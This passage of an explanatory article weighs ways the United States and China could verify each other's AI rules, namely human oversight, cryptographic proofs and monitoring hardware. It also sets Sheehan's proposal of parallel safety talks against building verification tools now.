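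| Proof | A calculation shows that the tested model produced a sample of the answers customers received | The mathematics, and that the sample is complete and fair |
| Infrastructure | Chips, network taps or a sealed computer system record which model is running | The equipment, and whoever made and guarded it |

Oversight is the only one of the three in regular use. METR and CAISI already practice some form of it, and the future Illinois auditors will too. It works well for unclear questions, such as whether a test was sensible, but badly between rivals, because Beijing has little reason to believe an auditor hired by an American company, or Washington a Chinese regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of verification methods doesn't cover how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing its rules at home.

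Proof requires the least trust in people. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, explains that one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. But someone still has to establish that the data are genuine, and even a perfect proof about one model gives no information about a second model in the next hall.

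Infrastructure could close that gap, because equipment in the building can record work that the host might not disclose. But it also depends more than the other approaches on hardware that engineers have yet to build and test against a hostile state.

Each of the three therefore makes up for some of what the others lack. Equipment records what ran, a proof connects the record to a particular model, and people judge whether the test was meaningful. Human oversight could begin with the early visits, while equipment and proofs belong mostly to the workload-check stage.

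Shih and colleagues also consider how both sides could come to trust the research itself. This may be their most practical contribution, since a government is unlikely to accept a monitoring device that its rival designed alone. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will require more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry. No government has adopted the paper, but it shows that researchers from both countries can discuss verification in some detail in public. Dong Ting of Tsinghua takes a similar tone in a newspaper-style commentary published in August, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026).

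### Talking in parallel or building tools now

Sheehan would start with something more modest, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and that the most important decisions will be domestic. In his view, each country should make its own AI safer because that is in its own interest, whatever the other does. Meetings between them would spread good methods and give each a better idea of what the other is doing.

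Some of what they share could also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

Sheehan argues that experts who talk at length can tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, and that without any information each government will assume the other is being reckless. His argument doesn't require either side to believe the other's promises. The talks would have a real benefit that no power meter could provide, but Sheehan accepts that they guarantee nothing. A government could send excellent engineers while a separate team broke the rules, so the meetings would be better evidence of competence than of compliance.

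MacCarthy and Schonander want even more modest talks, with specialists meeting regularly but not bargaining or aiming for a binding treaty. Limits on releasing models might come up eventually, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. The ten years after Helsinki give reason to doubt that this would happen by itself.

The main argument for building verification tools now is that they take time to get working, as the X-ray machine at Votkinsk did. Sheehan concedes that parallel measures may prove insufficient and says the countries would then have to adapt quickly. They couldn't do that if the tools didn't exist. IFP therefore recommends that Washington use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures as well as joint guidelines, and describes the purpose as creating "option value". Neither government would have to commit to a limit.

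The main difficulty is knowing what to build. Amodo says that some tools would help verify many kinds of rule but others only a single claim, and it wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Without that guidance, engineers could spend years on a device for a rule that nobody adopts. Even working devices might not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

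On balance, the case for starting now is stronger because the two plans hardly compete. Talks between experts cost little and are already under way. Developing instruments is cheap compared with building the data centers they would monitor, and much of the work needs no agreement between governments. The plans conflict only if the talks exclude verification because it seems too much like arms control. Each country would then develop its own equipment and have good reason to reject the other's.

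A joint experiment in measuring computing jobs, like the 1988 nuclear experiment, would fit within the technical exchange Bessent has described and meet Cai's demand for reciprocity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but AsiaOne lists tariff issues as the unfinished business for that meeting.
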